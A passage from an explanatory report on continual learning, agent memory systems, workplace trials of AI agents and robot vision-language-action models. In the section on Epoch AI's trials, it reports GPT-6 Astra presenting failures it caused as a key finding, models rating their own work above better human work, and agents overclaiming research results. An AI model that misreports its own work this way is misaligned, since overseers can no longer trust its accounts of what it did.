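$Z$ holds the block's internal activity at each token in the chunk, and $\hat V$ holds vectors that represent the tokens just after it. The update therefore links the activity at each token to the tokens that followed. If the text contains "Mira Voss signed", a later "Mira" produces activity similar to the first, and the changed matrix makes "Voss" more likely. Induction heads do much the same thing by attending to the earlier text, whereas this update stores the link in the weights. Earlier methods linked each token with itself. Feng and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, their update raises the score of the correct next token, while the earlier kind barely changes it.

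A fair test of the method compared two copies of Qwen3-4B that had the same further training on about 35 billion tokens, with in-place updates in only one. On RULER, a set of tests that includes finding facts in long texts, the updates raised accuracy modestly at longer lengths, from 74.3% to 78.7% at 64,000 tokens and from 74.8% to 77.0% at 128,000. At 4,000 tokens, accuracy fell slightly, from 96.6% to 96.1%.

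The method doesn't show lasting memory, because it resets the changed weights to their original values at the start of each new document. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) class test-time training in general as a kind of in-context learning whose knowledge "does not persist once the current context is removed". On this view, a model can learn the filing scheme on Monday by changing its weights and still retain none of it on Friday. Developers could skip the reset, but then training on each document would start to overwrite what the model had learned from the last one, as training on task B did with task A.

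### Lower loss without usable memory

Researchers often judge test-time training by whether it lowers the prediction loss, which can also be expressed as perplexity. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a lower loss means a model can use what it read. They made up access codes, showed a model one sentence containing a code, applied a single LoRA update, removed the sentence and asked for the code.

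| Model | Change in loss on the sentence | Change in loss on the answer | Codes recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | −1.15 | −0.67 | 0 of 48 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.22 | −0.53 | 0 of 48 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.97 | −0.50 | 0 of 48 |

Every model had learned something by the usual measure, loss, but none could produce a single code. A fall of 0.5 in the loss on a token multiplies its probability by about 1.65. If the right token had a probability of 5%, it now has about 8%, but the model still outputs a different token if that one is more likely.

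A single, stronger update improved recall but did a lot of damage to unrelated answers. The smallest model recalled 73% of the codes when asked directly and 54% when the question was reworded, but its score on unrelated questions, which should have stayed the same, fell from 97.9% to 9.7%.

Song's team proposes that anyone who claims a method gives a model memory should test for it directly. Their tests would look something like this at the accounting firm:

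| Test | Example |
|---|---|
| Recall without the original text | On Friday, ask where a tax letter goes |
| Different wording | Ask where to put "this notice from the tax office" |
| Delay | Ask again after a lot of unrelated work |
| Locality | Check that answers about other subjects haven't changed |
| Conflict | Change the rule in March, then check that only the new rule comes back |
| Matched comparison | Give another copy of the assistant the same explanation as a note |

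The last test matters because a note in external memory may work better than a weight update. In all 72 cases of the team's conflict test, the updated model gave neither the old code nor the corrected one. With an external memory that replaced the old entry, the model gave only the corrected code in 68 cases. But when the researchers added misleading entries that resembled the question, a standard search of the memory ranked the right entry first in none of 48 cases.

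One LoRA step is about the weakest update anyone would try, so the zeros are weak evidence about more elaborate methods, and Song's team doesn't claim otherwise. But the zeros show that a lower loss can't replace a test of memory. The team also reviewed 24 earlier papers by the same standard. Most had shown that a model could adapt to a stream of text or store information internally, but not that it could later use a fact a user had mentioned once. In-Place Test-Time Training, for example, had shown adaptation to a stream of text.

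### Parts of a network that learn at different speeds

An ordinary transformer has two extremes of memory. Attention responds to every new token but keeps nothing after the context ends, and the feedforward blocks keep what they learned in training but never change. *Nested Learning*, by Google researchers, proposes a range of speeds in between. It replaces each feedforward block with a chain of blocks, and block $\ell$ changes only once every $C_\ell$ tokens:

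$$\theta_\ell \leftarrow \theta_\ell - \eta_\ell \sum_{\text{last } C_\ell \text{ tokens}} \nabla L$$

The block stays fixed between updates. If the fast block updates every 500 tokens and the slow block every 2,000, the fast block changes four times for every change in the slow one. If new text overwrites something in the fast block, the slow block may still hold it. For language, $L$ is the usual next-token loss.

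The team built an architecture called Hope on this idea and also converted two existing Llama 3 models to it, one with 8 billion parameters, by training them further on 15 billion tokens. In one experiment, the converted models learned Kalamang and Manchu from material in their context, one after the other, and then translated from both into English. An ordinary model did well when it studied either language alone, but after studying both in a row, it lost most of what it had learned from the material. A version of Hope with three extra levels of memory did almost as well after both languages as the ordinary model did after one. This is good evidence that the extra levels reduce interference between lessons, but it doesn't show whether a lesson would last into a new session.

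The researchers also trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch. At that size, Hope averaged 58.0% on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 53.4% for a transformer trained on the same amount of text. But the full Hope design replaces attention with a compressed memory, and it was much worse at retrieving exact details. When the models had to find one fact among many similar ones in a 16,000-token text, Hope succeeded 14.8% of the time and a transformer 61.4%. A version of Hope that kept attention scored 60.8%.

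Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the work wasn't a breakthrough and was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". He said people still have to prepare the data and decide which parts of the model to update and when. Ali Behrouz, the lead author, said publicly that he doubted what he had presented was enough for continual learning.

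### Consolidation during "sleep"

Spreading knowledge over fast and slow blocks delays forgetting, but the slow blocks have limited room too. In *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers add periods when the model takes in nothing new and reorganises what it has. Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented the method to a wider audience in October 2026. The first stage moves knowledge from a fast block to a slower one:

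1. When a fast block is due for an update, the system computes the new weights but doesn't apply them yet.
2. It adds a small set of extra weights, similar to a LoRA, to the next slower block.
3. It sets up two versions of the model. The "teacher" still has the old fast block. The "student" has the new fast block and the extra weights.
4. It trains only the extra weights, until the student behaves like the teacher.
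5. It applies the update and clears any extra weights that earlier sleeps had added to the fast block.

The slower block therefore learns whatever the model is about to lose from the fast one. Everything else in the student stays frozen, as in the last row of the three-weight example. The training maximises

$$(1-\alpha)\,r - \alpha\,D$$

where $D$ is the distance between the student's and the teacher's predictions on text that the student writes. The reward $r$ comes from an exercise in which the student sees the start of a passage by the teacher and has to continue it. The student earns more if its continuation has the same meaning and similar wording. The researchers added this exercise because the student seemed to have the teacher's knowledge after plain distillation but made poor use of it.

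In the second stage, "dreaming", the model writes practice material about what it has recently learned. While it writes, the system also switches on randomly chosen parts of the network to mix in unrelated knowledge. The system then trains a temporary copy of the model on each selected piece and rewards the model if the copy's test score improves. Over time, the model gets better at writing useful training material.

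The team used questions about SQuAD passages to see how much the model could answer without the passage in front of it:

| Method | After one passage | After 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Training on the passage itself | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL, an earlier method that also writes its own training text | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep, two levels of memory | 48.1% | 44.3% |
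| Sleep, four levels of memory | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

Most of the gain comes from dreaming. This agrees with Yang's experiments on synthetic text, in which a model learned little from documents until another model had restated them in many ways. The improvement over SEAL is only two or three percentage points. In a test on ARC puzzles, a 1-billion-parameter model solved 80% with Sleep, 72.5% with SEAL and none with in-context learning. But the test had only eight puzzles, and the team had first removed those that the model couldn't solve under standard settings.

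By Song's standard, the SQuAD scores are stronger evidence than a lower loss would be, because they test recall without the original text. They don't measure what happens when a fact changes. Dreaming also needs a test to score the practice material against. SQuAD already has questions, but somebody would have to write them for the accounting firm. Nesov's automated practice tasks face the same difficulty.

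### Which side the results favour

Part of the dispute over scaling depends on whether these methods still train on next-token prediction and on how large a model each has worked on.

| Method | What the added training aims at | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|
| Continual backpropagation | Recognising images, or making a simulated robot walk | An 18-layer image network |
| Doc-to-LoRA | Matching the model's own answers with the document in context | 7 billion parameters |
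| In-Place Test-Time Training | Predicting the tokens that follow | 14 billion parameters |
| Nested Learning | Next-token prediction | 8 billion parameters (converted), 1.3 billion (from scratch) |
| Sleep | Matching an earlier state of the model, plus reinforcement learning | 8 billion parameters |

Success with any of these methods would not show that scaling alone is enough, because each adds something besides more computing power and data. In-Place Test-Time Training and Nested Learning come closest to doing so because they keep the objective and change only when and where the weights update, so both supporters and critics of scaling could cite their success. Continual backpropagation changes the update rule but not the objective, so researchers could in principle combine it with next-token prediction. Its success would support the case for a new learning method, though not necessarily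 a new architecture.

Doc-to-LoRA leaves the pretrained model unchanged, so someone who counts tools as part of scaling could count it too. But its network did worse when Charakorn and colleagues trained it to predict the words of the answers than when they trained it to match the full probabilities. In a comparison halfway through training, its relative score on SQuAD was 76% with prediction and 82% with matching.

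Sleep departs furthest from next-token prediction, but its results support a new way of training more than a new architecture. Increasing the levels of memory from two to four added 0.8 points after one passage and 1.9 points after 200. Dreaming, which works on an ordinary transformer, added about ten points or more.

Nobody knows whether the benefits would persist in a model a hundred times larger, or whether such a model would need them. The evidence on size is mixed. In Hou and colleagues' survey, larger language models forgot more, at least up to 7 billion parameters. In Dohare and colleagues' experiments, small networks lost the most capacity to learn, though even the largest lost some. In-Place Test-Time Training helped at 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, but each size used a different base model, so the results can't show how the benefit changes with size.

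The best evidence for the scaling side comes from a simpler method. Hou and colleagues report that Ibrahim and others continued next-token training on new text, raising the learning rate again at the start and mixing in a little of the original data. Models of up to 10 billion parameters learned the new text with almost no drop in performance on the old. A developer can therefore add a year of news to a model without retraining it from scratch. But this method uses a large body of text, and the accounting firm has only one short explanation and one correctly filed folder.

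## How deployed agents remember, and where they fall short

Commercial assistants mostly retain information as text or code in the harness rather than in their weights. Hou and colleagues sort this material into memories, skills (procedures an agent saves for reuse) and protocols (rules for how it should behave).

In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. In a comment on *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Gwern Branwen concluded that the software was looking up old snippets and adding a written summary of the user. Some people had wondered whether OpenAI was training a separate model for each user, but Branwen argued that a model retrained on someone's conversations should vaguely remember all of them. Users instead reported that ChatGPT recalled details from other sessions either fully or not at all, and that it drew on only a few sessions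 at a time.

Another commenter pointed out that a company saves money by sending each request to whichever machine is idle, which is harder if each user's version of the model sits on a particular machine. OpenAI may have changed its method since, but this commercial reason still applies.

### One exception to the filing rules

Suppose the employee at the accounting firm tells the assistant that one client, Harlow, is an exception. Harlow is under audit, so its old papers stay in the main archive until the audit ends in June. How well the assistant remembers this later depends on how its harness stores it.

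The simplest method is to keep everything in one long conversation. The employee's exact words stay available until the context window fills up, which may take months. But in July the context contains both the exception and the news that the audit has ended, perhaps 300,000 tokens apart, and the model has to infer that the exception no longer applies.

When the harness compacts the conversation, it may shorten the exception to "Harlow's old papers stay in the main archive". Without the reason and the end date, the assistant will still apply the rule in July. It might also mistake the exception for an error and undo it. Dwarkesh Patel describes having this problem with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025). Claude Code often undid an improvement that the two of them had worked hard to find, because the summary left out why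 they had made it.

A notes file is more dependable. Claude Code loads a file called CLAUDE.md at the start of every session, so a line about Harlow in that file would always be in the context. But somebody has to delete the line in June. If nobody prunes the file, it may contain hundreds of exceptions after two years, many out of date, and the model has to read them all before filing any letters.

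Retrieval avoids this by keeping notes in a separate store and fetching only those that resemble the current request. Suppose the store has thirty notes about Harlow's invoices and the harness fetches five. If a colleague asks on Friday where a 2013 Harlow invoice should go, the harness may fetch five notes about invoices and miss the one about the audit, which ranks sixth. If the colleague attaches the invoice and writes only "file this", the search may not include Harlow's name. A similarity search may also return the old rule without the correction, unless the store tracks dates.

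A user profile is a short description of a person, such as "accountant at a small firm, prefers brief answers". It can improve the tone of every reply but is too short to cover Harlow. It also belongs to one user, so what the employee taught the assistant on Monday isn't available to the colleague on Friday.

Users disagree about how much this helps. Branwen saw no clear, large benefit, but another commenter on the same essay found that GPT-4o seemed more intelligent as its memory file filled up. Both accounts are impressions from 2025, and a model that knows a user's tastes can easily seem more intelligent than it is.

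### What a growing memory costs

Storage is cheap, but a model has to process its memory again every time it uses it. Farhat, Desmond and Kyrillidis (2026), in *Decoupling Memory from Context*, worked out how the cost grows. Suppose each of $N$ tasks adds a lesson of $B$ tokens. If the model reads its whole memory for every task, the total it reads is

$$B + 2B + \dots + NB = \frac{B\,N(N+1)}{2}$$

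If it instead retrieves at most $K$ lessons per task, the total is at most $NKB$. Doubling the number of tasks roughly quadruples the reading in the first case but only doubles it in the second.

The assistant in the earlier example does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of memories for each. After fifty days, it has 500,000 tokens of memory. If it rereads all its memories for every task, it has read about 125 million tokens by then, compared with 1.25 million if retrieval is limited to 2,500 tokens per task. At $1 per million tokens, the price Farhat and colleagues assume for Claude Haiku 4.5, that is $125 compared with $1.25. An expense of $125 is affordable for one assistant, but it would quadruple by day 100, when the memory would fill a million-token window.

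The team's own system, GraphMemory, stores lessons as points in a network and links those that may be useful together:

1. A model reads an index, which has a short key for each lesson, and picks up to six lessons.
2. The software follows links from those lessons, best-rated first, for up to two steps. It stops at twelve lessons or 2,500 tokens.
3. The main model answers the question with these lessons in its context.
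4. Another call to the model judges whether each link between lessons helped or did harm.
5. A final call adds or revises lessons and links.

A link's rating is $(S+1)/(S+F+2)$, where $S$ is the evidence that it helped and $F$ is the evidence that it did harm. A new link starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.67 after three clearly helpful uses and one harmful one. At the accounting firm, a link from the ten-year rule to the Harlow exception could bring up the exception even when the request resembled only the rule.

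Farhat and colleagues compared GraphMemory with ACE, which keeps a single playbook and did poorly on CL-Bench. They had both systems build a memory from practice questions in two financial tests, then measured accuracy on new questions.

| Test and model | Before | With GraphMemory | With ACE | Cost of building GraphMemory | Cost of building ACE's playbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORMULA, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70% | 81% | 85% | $24 | $157 |
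| FORMULA, Qwen3.8-27B | 67–69% | 84% | 83% | $5 | $26 |
| FINER, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 75% | 78% | $68 | $392 |

GraphMemory cost over 80% less to build each time. The accuracy figures are less informative because the tests had only 200 and 441 questions, and the team says it still needs to repeat the runs. A gap of three or four points could be chance. On FINER, Haiku scored the same with GraphMemory as with no memory, so the cheaper system was not clearly better value.

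ACE's playbook did show signs of crowding. With Haiku, the researchers had to cap it at 80,000 tokens, and accuracy rose quickly, then levelled off or declined as the playbook approached the cap. GraphMemory improved more slowly but kept improving, though it took about 1.8 times as long to answer each question. Its index still grows with every lesson. If GraphMemory's first step picks nothing relevant, the model answers without memory, even if the right lesson is stored.

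### Patel's case against models as employees

When Patel wrote his essay in June 2025, he had spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools to help produce his podcast. The tools tidied transcripts, suggested clips to post and wrote essays with him. He rated the results five out of ten, even though these are short, text-only tasks that should have suited the models well.

The model's lack of improvement bothered him more than the quality of its writing. When they worked on an essay, its first few paragraphs were bad, so he rewrote one and showed it the result. Its next suggestions were then sometimes good, but by the next session it had lost what it had learned about his taste. His human editors had become excellent by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked, without anyone having to build them a practice environment for each part of the job.

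Patel compares prompting to a way of teaching the saxophone in which each student gets only one attempt. At the student's first mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. No student would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became.

The analogy understates what a well-built harness can do, because it can pass on far more than notes. For Patel's essays, it could supply every draft next to his rewrite, much like the searchable log that helped agents in ARC-AGI-3. That is more like letting the next student hear all the earlier lessons. But Patel's point is stronger for skills that are hard to describe. He thinks summaries suit software engineering better than most work because so much of it is already text.

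Trenton Bricken of Anthropic had told Patel that, even if AI progress stalled, companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years. Patel thought that if progress stalled, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, because a model that does many subtasks passably still can't build up context as an employee does. He gave even odds that by 2028 AI could handle a small business's taxes from start to finish, and even odds that by 2032 it could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person. He expected that ability to learn to matter enormously, because copies of a model working in many different jobs could pool what they learned.

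Patel's doubts about taxes came partly from how poorly models operated computers at the time, and they have since improved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task. Forty minutes is much less than a week of chasing receipts and emailing people for invoices, so his 2028 bet remains open.

In another essay that December, Patel argued that if models will soon learn on the job, training them in practice environments is pointless, and if they won't, AGI isn't close. He gave the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. Training a model to recognise macrophages is easy enough, but the biologist's job consists of many small tasks like this, each particular to her lab, and building a training pipeline for every one would never be worthwhile.

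The biologist example is more convincing than the dilemma. Even a model that learned well on the job would take time to learn Excel, so it makes sense for a developer to teach it once rather than have millions of customers' assistants each learn it. Amodei's defence of broad practice also applies here. This reasoning is harder to apply to the biologist's small tasks, because no developer will ever hear about most of them.

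### Lambert's reply

Nathan Lambert, whose 2024 work introduced RLVR, answered Patel's June essay that August in his newsletter Interconnects. He called continual learning, as Patel had presented it, "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He thought Patel's models failed largely because nobody had given them what an employee knows. Lambert had never met anyone who had put all the relevant context of their job into a form that a language model could easily read, and he hadn't done so himself. GPT-5 Pro estimated that everything he had published in the newsletter came to only 500,000 tokens, which would have fit in some context windows at the time. He thought a model could easily give him useful advice on presentation if each post were labelled by topic and by how well it did.

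Lambert expected better management of personal context in 2026, but he thought AI companies would need until about 2027 to make a model's use of it feel like rapid adaptation. Several models would work together, retrieve the right material and reason about it at length, and the result would look "indistinguishable from continual learning". He didn't expect these systems to learn the way people do, and he saw no reason why they should.

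The two men agree on more than their headlines suggest. Lambert accepted that the language models of 2025 were "hopeless" at continual learning without new memory features. He also conceded that his kind of continual learning might not lead to what AI leaders call superintelligence, because tasks such as original biological research require skills that a model must learn in training. Patel expected companies to release an early, broken version of continual learning before the real thing. They disagree mainly about whether stored text can replace six months of experience on the job.

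Some later results favour Lambert. OpenAI's change of harness on ARC-AGI-3 and the success of plain in-context learning on CL-Bench both fit his proposal to use more context and computing power. Patel can answer that models learned little or nothing on several of CL-Bench's tasks, even with all their earlier work in context. METR's time horizons aren't evidence for either side, because they leave out experience with a project.

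Lambert's claim is also hard to test as stated, because "indistinguishable" depends on who is looking and for how long. An assistant with good retrieval might pass for a learner for a week, while its stored notes are few and recent, but be easy to tell from a human colleague after two years.

### Models on Epoch AI's own tasks

In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho gave agents three tasks from the organisation, mostly from his own job, to see how close models are to doing its staff's work. The agents failed all three. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, Ho spent only 30 to 60 minutes on each task and could have done much more to improve the results.

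The organisation ran a larger trial in October, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. It included 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each of the six models had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task with no human help.

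*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye would still have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it, so the score doesn't mean that the models could do 65% of the job. Somebody would also have to check each report to find the requirements it missed.

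One failure that bears on the argument between Patel and Lambert came in a graphic design task. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's style but still produced a cluttered chart, whereas a human designer made a clean, simple one. The model had the examples throughout, so better memory would have helped only if it had stored something more useful than those examples. Lambert proposes supplying more context, but here the model failed to use the context it already had.

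In the other case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A junior researcher might make the same mistake, but Patel would expect the researcher to learn from it and Astra to repeat it next month. The trial couldn't test whether Astra would, because it included only one attempt per task.

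Epoch AI published another round in November, with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's general index of model scores. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

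This last habit may be the most serious for an agent meant to learn from experience. An agent that writes its own notes must judge which of its attempts went well. If it rates its cluttered chart above the designer's clean one, it will save the wrong lesson, and a more reliable memory will only preserve the mistake. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, found a related problem in October. They asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved at most 15% of the paper's improvement, and Owen and Bye warn in their subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise".

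The November finding that no model met the standard on any task understates what the models can do, because Epoch AI drops tasks that they can already do. It had removed basic chart-making from the October trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and staff now partly automate that step.

More importantly, both trials measured something like an employee's performance on the first day. A new hire who met 65% of the requirements on the first attempt might be excellent by the third month. To test Patel's argument, Epoch AI would have to keep an agent in the job for several weeks, correct its work as a manager would, and compare it with a copy that lost its memory every night. If the first agent steadily improved more than the copy, Lambert would have good evidence that stored context can substitute for learning. If both kept making the same mistakes, Patel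 would be right about that model in that harness.

### Separating the model from its surroundings

Trials on paid work have a similar limitation. The Remote Labor Index uses 240 freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compared the agents' work with a paid professional's. When the index came out, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that by July 2026 Claude Fable 5 did so on 16.1%, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

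That is a more than sixfold rise in eight months, but better models may not account for all of it. According to the announcement, reposted by the website Human Progress, the newer models also had stronger scaffolds. Running the old model in the new scaffold would show how much each contributed. The projects are also one-off commissions, so an agent would gain nothing from remembering a client's preferences.

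Judgements of a single model can differ just as widely. In September the engineering newsletter Latent Space reported using more than 20 billion tokens of GPT-6 Astra on every practical task its staff could think of, and described it as one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". A month later, Epoch AI found that the same model couldn't reliably do Epoch AI's own work. Both may be right, because software projects come with documentation and tests that show an agent when it has failed, while a research organisation needs someone to judge which experiment is worth running. Latent Space's staff could also choose their tasks and try again, but Epoch AI allowed the model one attempt with no help.

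How much an agent learns also depends on its employer, because it can learn only from what the employer records and tells it, and firms vary a great deal in how much they write down. An agent could improve for months at an accounting firm that explains every correction, while the same model in the same harness could fail to improve at all at a firm where staff move misfiled letters to the right folder without telling it.

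## Robot trials and the ability to act in the physical world

The accounting firm's assistant has so far worked only on a computer. If the forty documents are on paper, something has to pick them up, find the right cabinet and open the drawer. To get robots to do such work, many companies build vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. These models are developed from language models, so their trials are the most direct evidence on whether the methods behind ChatGPT can produce physical skill.

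### How a language model moves an arm

Google announced the first of these models, RT-2, in July 2023. It grew out of PaLM-E, a language model that could also take in images. PaLM-E could write an order such as "move the blue block to the left", but a second, smaller model had to turn the order into movement. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, explains that the RT-2 team dropped the smaller model and trained the large one to write out the movement itself, as a row of numbers:

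`1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217`

The first number marks whether to carry on. The next three give a position for the gripper, the three after that its angle, and the last how far it should open. The robot works in a loop:

1. It sends a camera image to a data centre, with a prompt such as "What action should the robot take to move coke can to Taylor Swift?"
2. The model predicts the row of numbers, one token after another.
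3. The robot moves its arm a few inches.
4. The loop starts again with a new image, perhaps dozens of times for one task.

This is ordinary next-token prediction. The model is trained to give a high probability to the numbers that record what a human operator did next. Taylor Swift never appeared in the robot data, but the model had learned to recognize her face from the web and moved the can to her photograph. It couldn't learn how to move an arm from the web, so Google's staff steered 13 robots by remote control for 17 months and recorded more than 130,000 demonstrations, or about 20 per robot per day.

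Writing movements as tokens can make them less precise and slower to generate. RT-2 divides each range of movement into 256 steps, so if a range covers half a metre, neighbouring positions are 2 millimetres apart. A large model that generates one number at a time is also slow, and the biggest version of RT-2 produced only one to three commands a second.

### Continuous movement

Newer models usually add a part that generates smooth movement directly. For example, Physical Intelligence's π0.7 combines a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters and an "action expert" with 860 million (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*, 2026). The action expert produces the next 50 steps of movement at once, which is one second's worth on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 steps and then switches to a newer plan.

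The action expert uses a method called flow matching. During training, the system mixes a demonstrated movement $a$ with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$a_\tau = (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon + \tau\,a$$

The network takes the mixture, the camera images and the instruction as input, and learns to output $a-\varepsilon$, the direction from the noise to the real movement. In use, it starts from pure noise and takes five small steps in the direction it predicts to turn the noise into a usable movement.

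If half the demonstrators reached around a cup on the left and half on the right, a network trained to predict the average movement would drive the arm straight into the cup. Flow matching would instead produce a movement around one side or the other, depending on the noise it started from. RT-2 could also go around one side, because it selected its actions from a set of tokens. Flow matching's advantages over tokens are mainly speed and precision.

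π0.7 hasn't abandoned next-token prediction. Its larger part still trains by predicting movement tokens with the usual loss, and the researchers stop the action expert's training from altering it. Both parts also learn to do what the demonstrator did next. It seems fair to call π0.7 an extension of the prediction method, though not evidence for the purest claim about tokens and scale. A closer test of that claim is PsiBorg, described in NeuroAI Lab's *Robot Capabilities as Probabilistic Inference over Next Token Prediction*. It handles images, depth, motion and actions all as tokens in one GPT-style network. So far its makers have presented it in videos, with a paper still to come.

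### New rooms, appliances and robot bodies

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, giving it sequences of three to six instructions, such as tidying up or wiping a spill. It followed far more of the instructions than the company's earlier models did. They also asked it to put the rubbish with the dirty dishes and the dishes in the rubbish, the reverse of what its training data always showed. Earlier models tended to repeat what was in the data, but π0.7 often followed the instruction.

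The most informative trial of π0.7 used a large two-armed robot for which the company had collected no laundry data. Its arms are longer and heavier than those of the robots in the folding demonstrations, and they approach the table from the sides. π0.7 folded a T-shirt 80% of the time. Ten expert operators, who averaged 375 hours of experience controlling robots remotely but had never folded a shirt with this one, succeeded 80.6% of the time. The model also changed its technique, gripping the cloth from directly above, whereas the human demonstrators had tilted the gripper. This is good evidence that it learned something more general than a set of motions. However, the operators were on their first attempts and would presumably have improved within hours, while π0.7 could improve only with more training.

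π0.7 still needed help with longer tasks. According to Ai and colleagues, simply asking it to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer would not work, so a person coached it with instructions such as "open the air fryer". They then trained a second model on records of the coaching to issue the instructions, and the robot performed about as well without the person as it had with them. Nobody had to demonstrate the movements, and the coaching was close to how the firm's employee would explain the cabinets, but the robot retained the lesson only because engineers trained a model on it afterwards.

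π0.7's success rate was often above 90% on tasks in its training data and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. At 80%, a robot filing forty letters would get eight of them wrong. Ai and colleagues also admit that they can't say for certain which tasks are new, because the dataset is so large. It contained no robot data on loading an air fryer, for instance, but similar appliances did appear in videos of people and in data from other laboratories.

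### What developers measured

In April 2026 a rival company, Generalist, released GEN-1. According to The Robot Report, it averaged a 99% success rate on a set of simple tasks, compared with 64% for earlier models. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 in July. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a humanoid that walks to a table, picks up a watering can and puts it in a green bin on the bottom shelf. One model plans the job and a separate vision-language-action model carries it out, which counts as "acting unaided" only under the lenient reading. eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2* gives some success rates from DeepMind's charts.

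| Model | Trial | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 | Tasks in the training data | Often over 90% |
| π0.7 | New tasks, or new pairings of task and robot | 60–80% |
| GEN-1 | Simple tasks, each after about an hour of robot data | 99% on average |
| Gemini Robotics 2 | Precise insertion with a two-fingered gripper | 89.6% |
| Gemini Robotics 2 | Ziplock bag with a five-fingered hand | 40% |

The companies chose different tasks and prepared for them differently, so these figures are a poor basis for ranking them. They do suggest that robots are most easily made reliable on rehearsed tasks with simple grippers. Google DeepMind writes in a caption that multi-finger manipulation "remains challenging". In November its product page *Gemini Robotics 2.5* claimed "human-level dexterity" for the next version but gave no trial figures. In July the company had still described that as a goal.

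Long runs without help are a better guide to usefulness than a success rate from a few dozen attempts. Elite Robots (2026), which supplied hardware for GEN-1, reported more than 1,800 block stackings and more than 200 box foldings without human intervention. But a robot that failed 1.5% of the time would still have a 5% chance of folding 200 boxes in a row, so the true failure rate could be that high, or much lower. By the same calculation, the failure rate for blocks could be as high as about one or two in a thousand. Both figures assume that the table, lighting and objects stay the same.

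Other companies have reported long runs. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, said in November 2025 that its machines had worked for more than 1,250 hours at a BMW plant and loaded over 90,000 sheet-metal parts. The same month, Physical Intelligence presented π*0.6, a model it had improved through reinforcement learning on real tasks, and reported that a robot running it had made espresso for 13 hours. These runs show that a robot can keep doing a job it knows. They are weak evidence about new jobs, since loading the 90,000th part takes much the same skill as loading the first.

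Videos are even weaker evidence. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) shows a wheel loader with no operator inside filling a dump truck in Utah, in footage played at twice the real speed. Another company's robot smooths the edges of parts used to build robots like itself, after its makers spent four days working on the model. A video shows that the machine did the job at least once, but viewers can't tell how many attempts failed or whether anyone was supervising the loader remotely.

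According to the same announcement, these companies collected demonstrations, trained a model, tested it on the robot and used the failures to decide what to collect next. Physical Intelligence found this pattern across very different jobs, from handling inside-out clothes to scooping an ingredient that wouldn't stay in the scoop. At the accounting firm, an engineer would have to do the same for the cabinets before the firm could trust the robot with them.

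### Moving the object

A robot can do well on a standard test without having learned the task in general. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) compared two models on LIBERO-Object, a benchmark in which a simulated robot handles objects. Both X-VLA and π0.5, an older Physical Intelligence model, succeeded about 98% of the time from the standard starting positions. When the testers moved the objects to other positions, where a third model usually succeeded, π0.5's success rate fell to 89.5% and X-VLA's to 22.1%. Adding two ordinary words to the end of the instruction also lowered both models' scores.

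X-VLA had apparently learned something closer to a set of specific movement paths than a general skill. The benchmark results alone gave no reason to prefer π0.5.

Tests by other teams can also give much lower scores than developers' own. *LM-X* (2026) compared three models on seven tasks across four kinds of real robot, training each model on the same demonstrations and running 20 trials per task. π0.5 succeeded 36.4% of the time, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 50.7%, and the researchers' own model 73.5%. These results show that a general robot model can fail often on unfamiliar hardware, even after training on the task. However, the researchers had an interest in their own model doing best, and π0.5 dates from April 2025, so the test doesn't show how well π0.7 would have done.

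### A thousand tasks from one demonstration each

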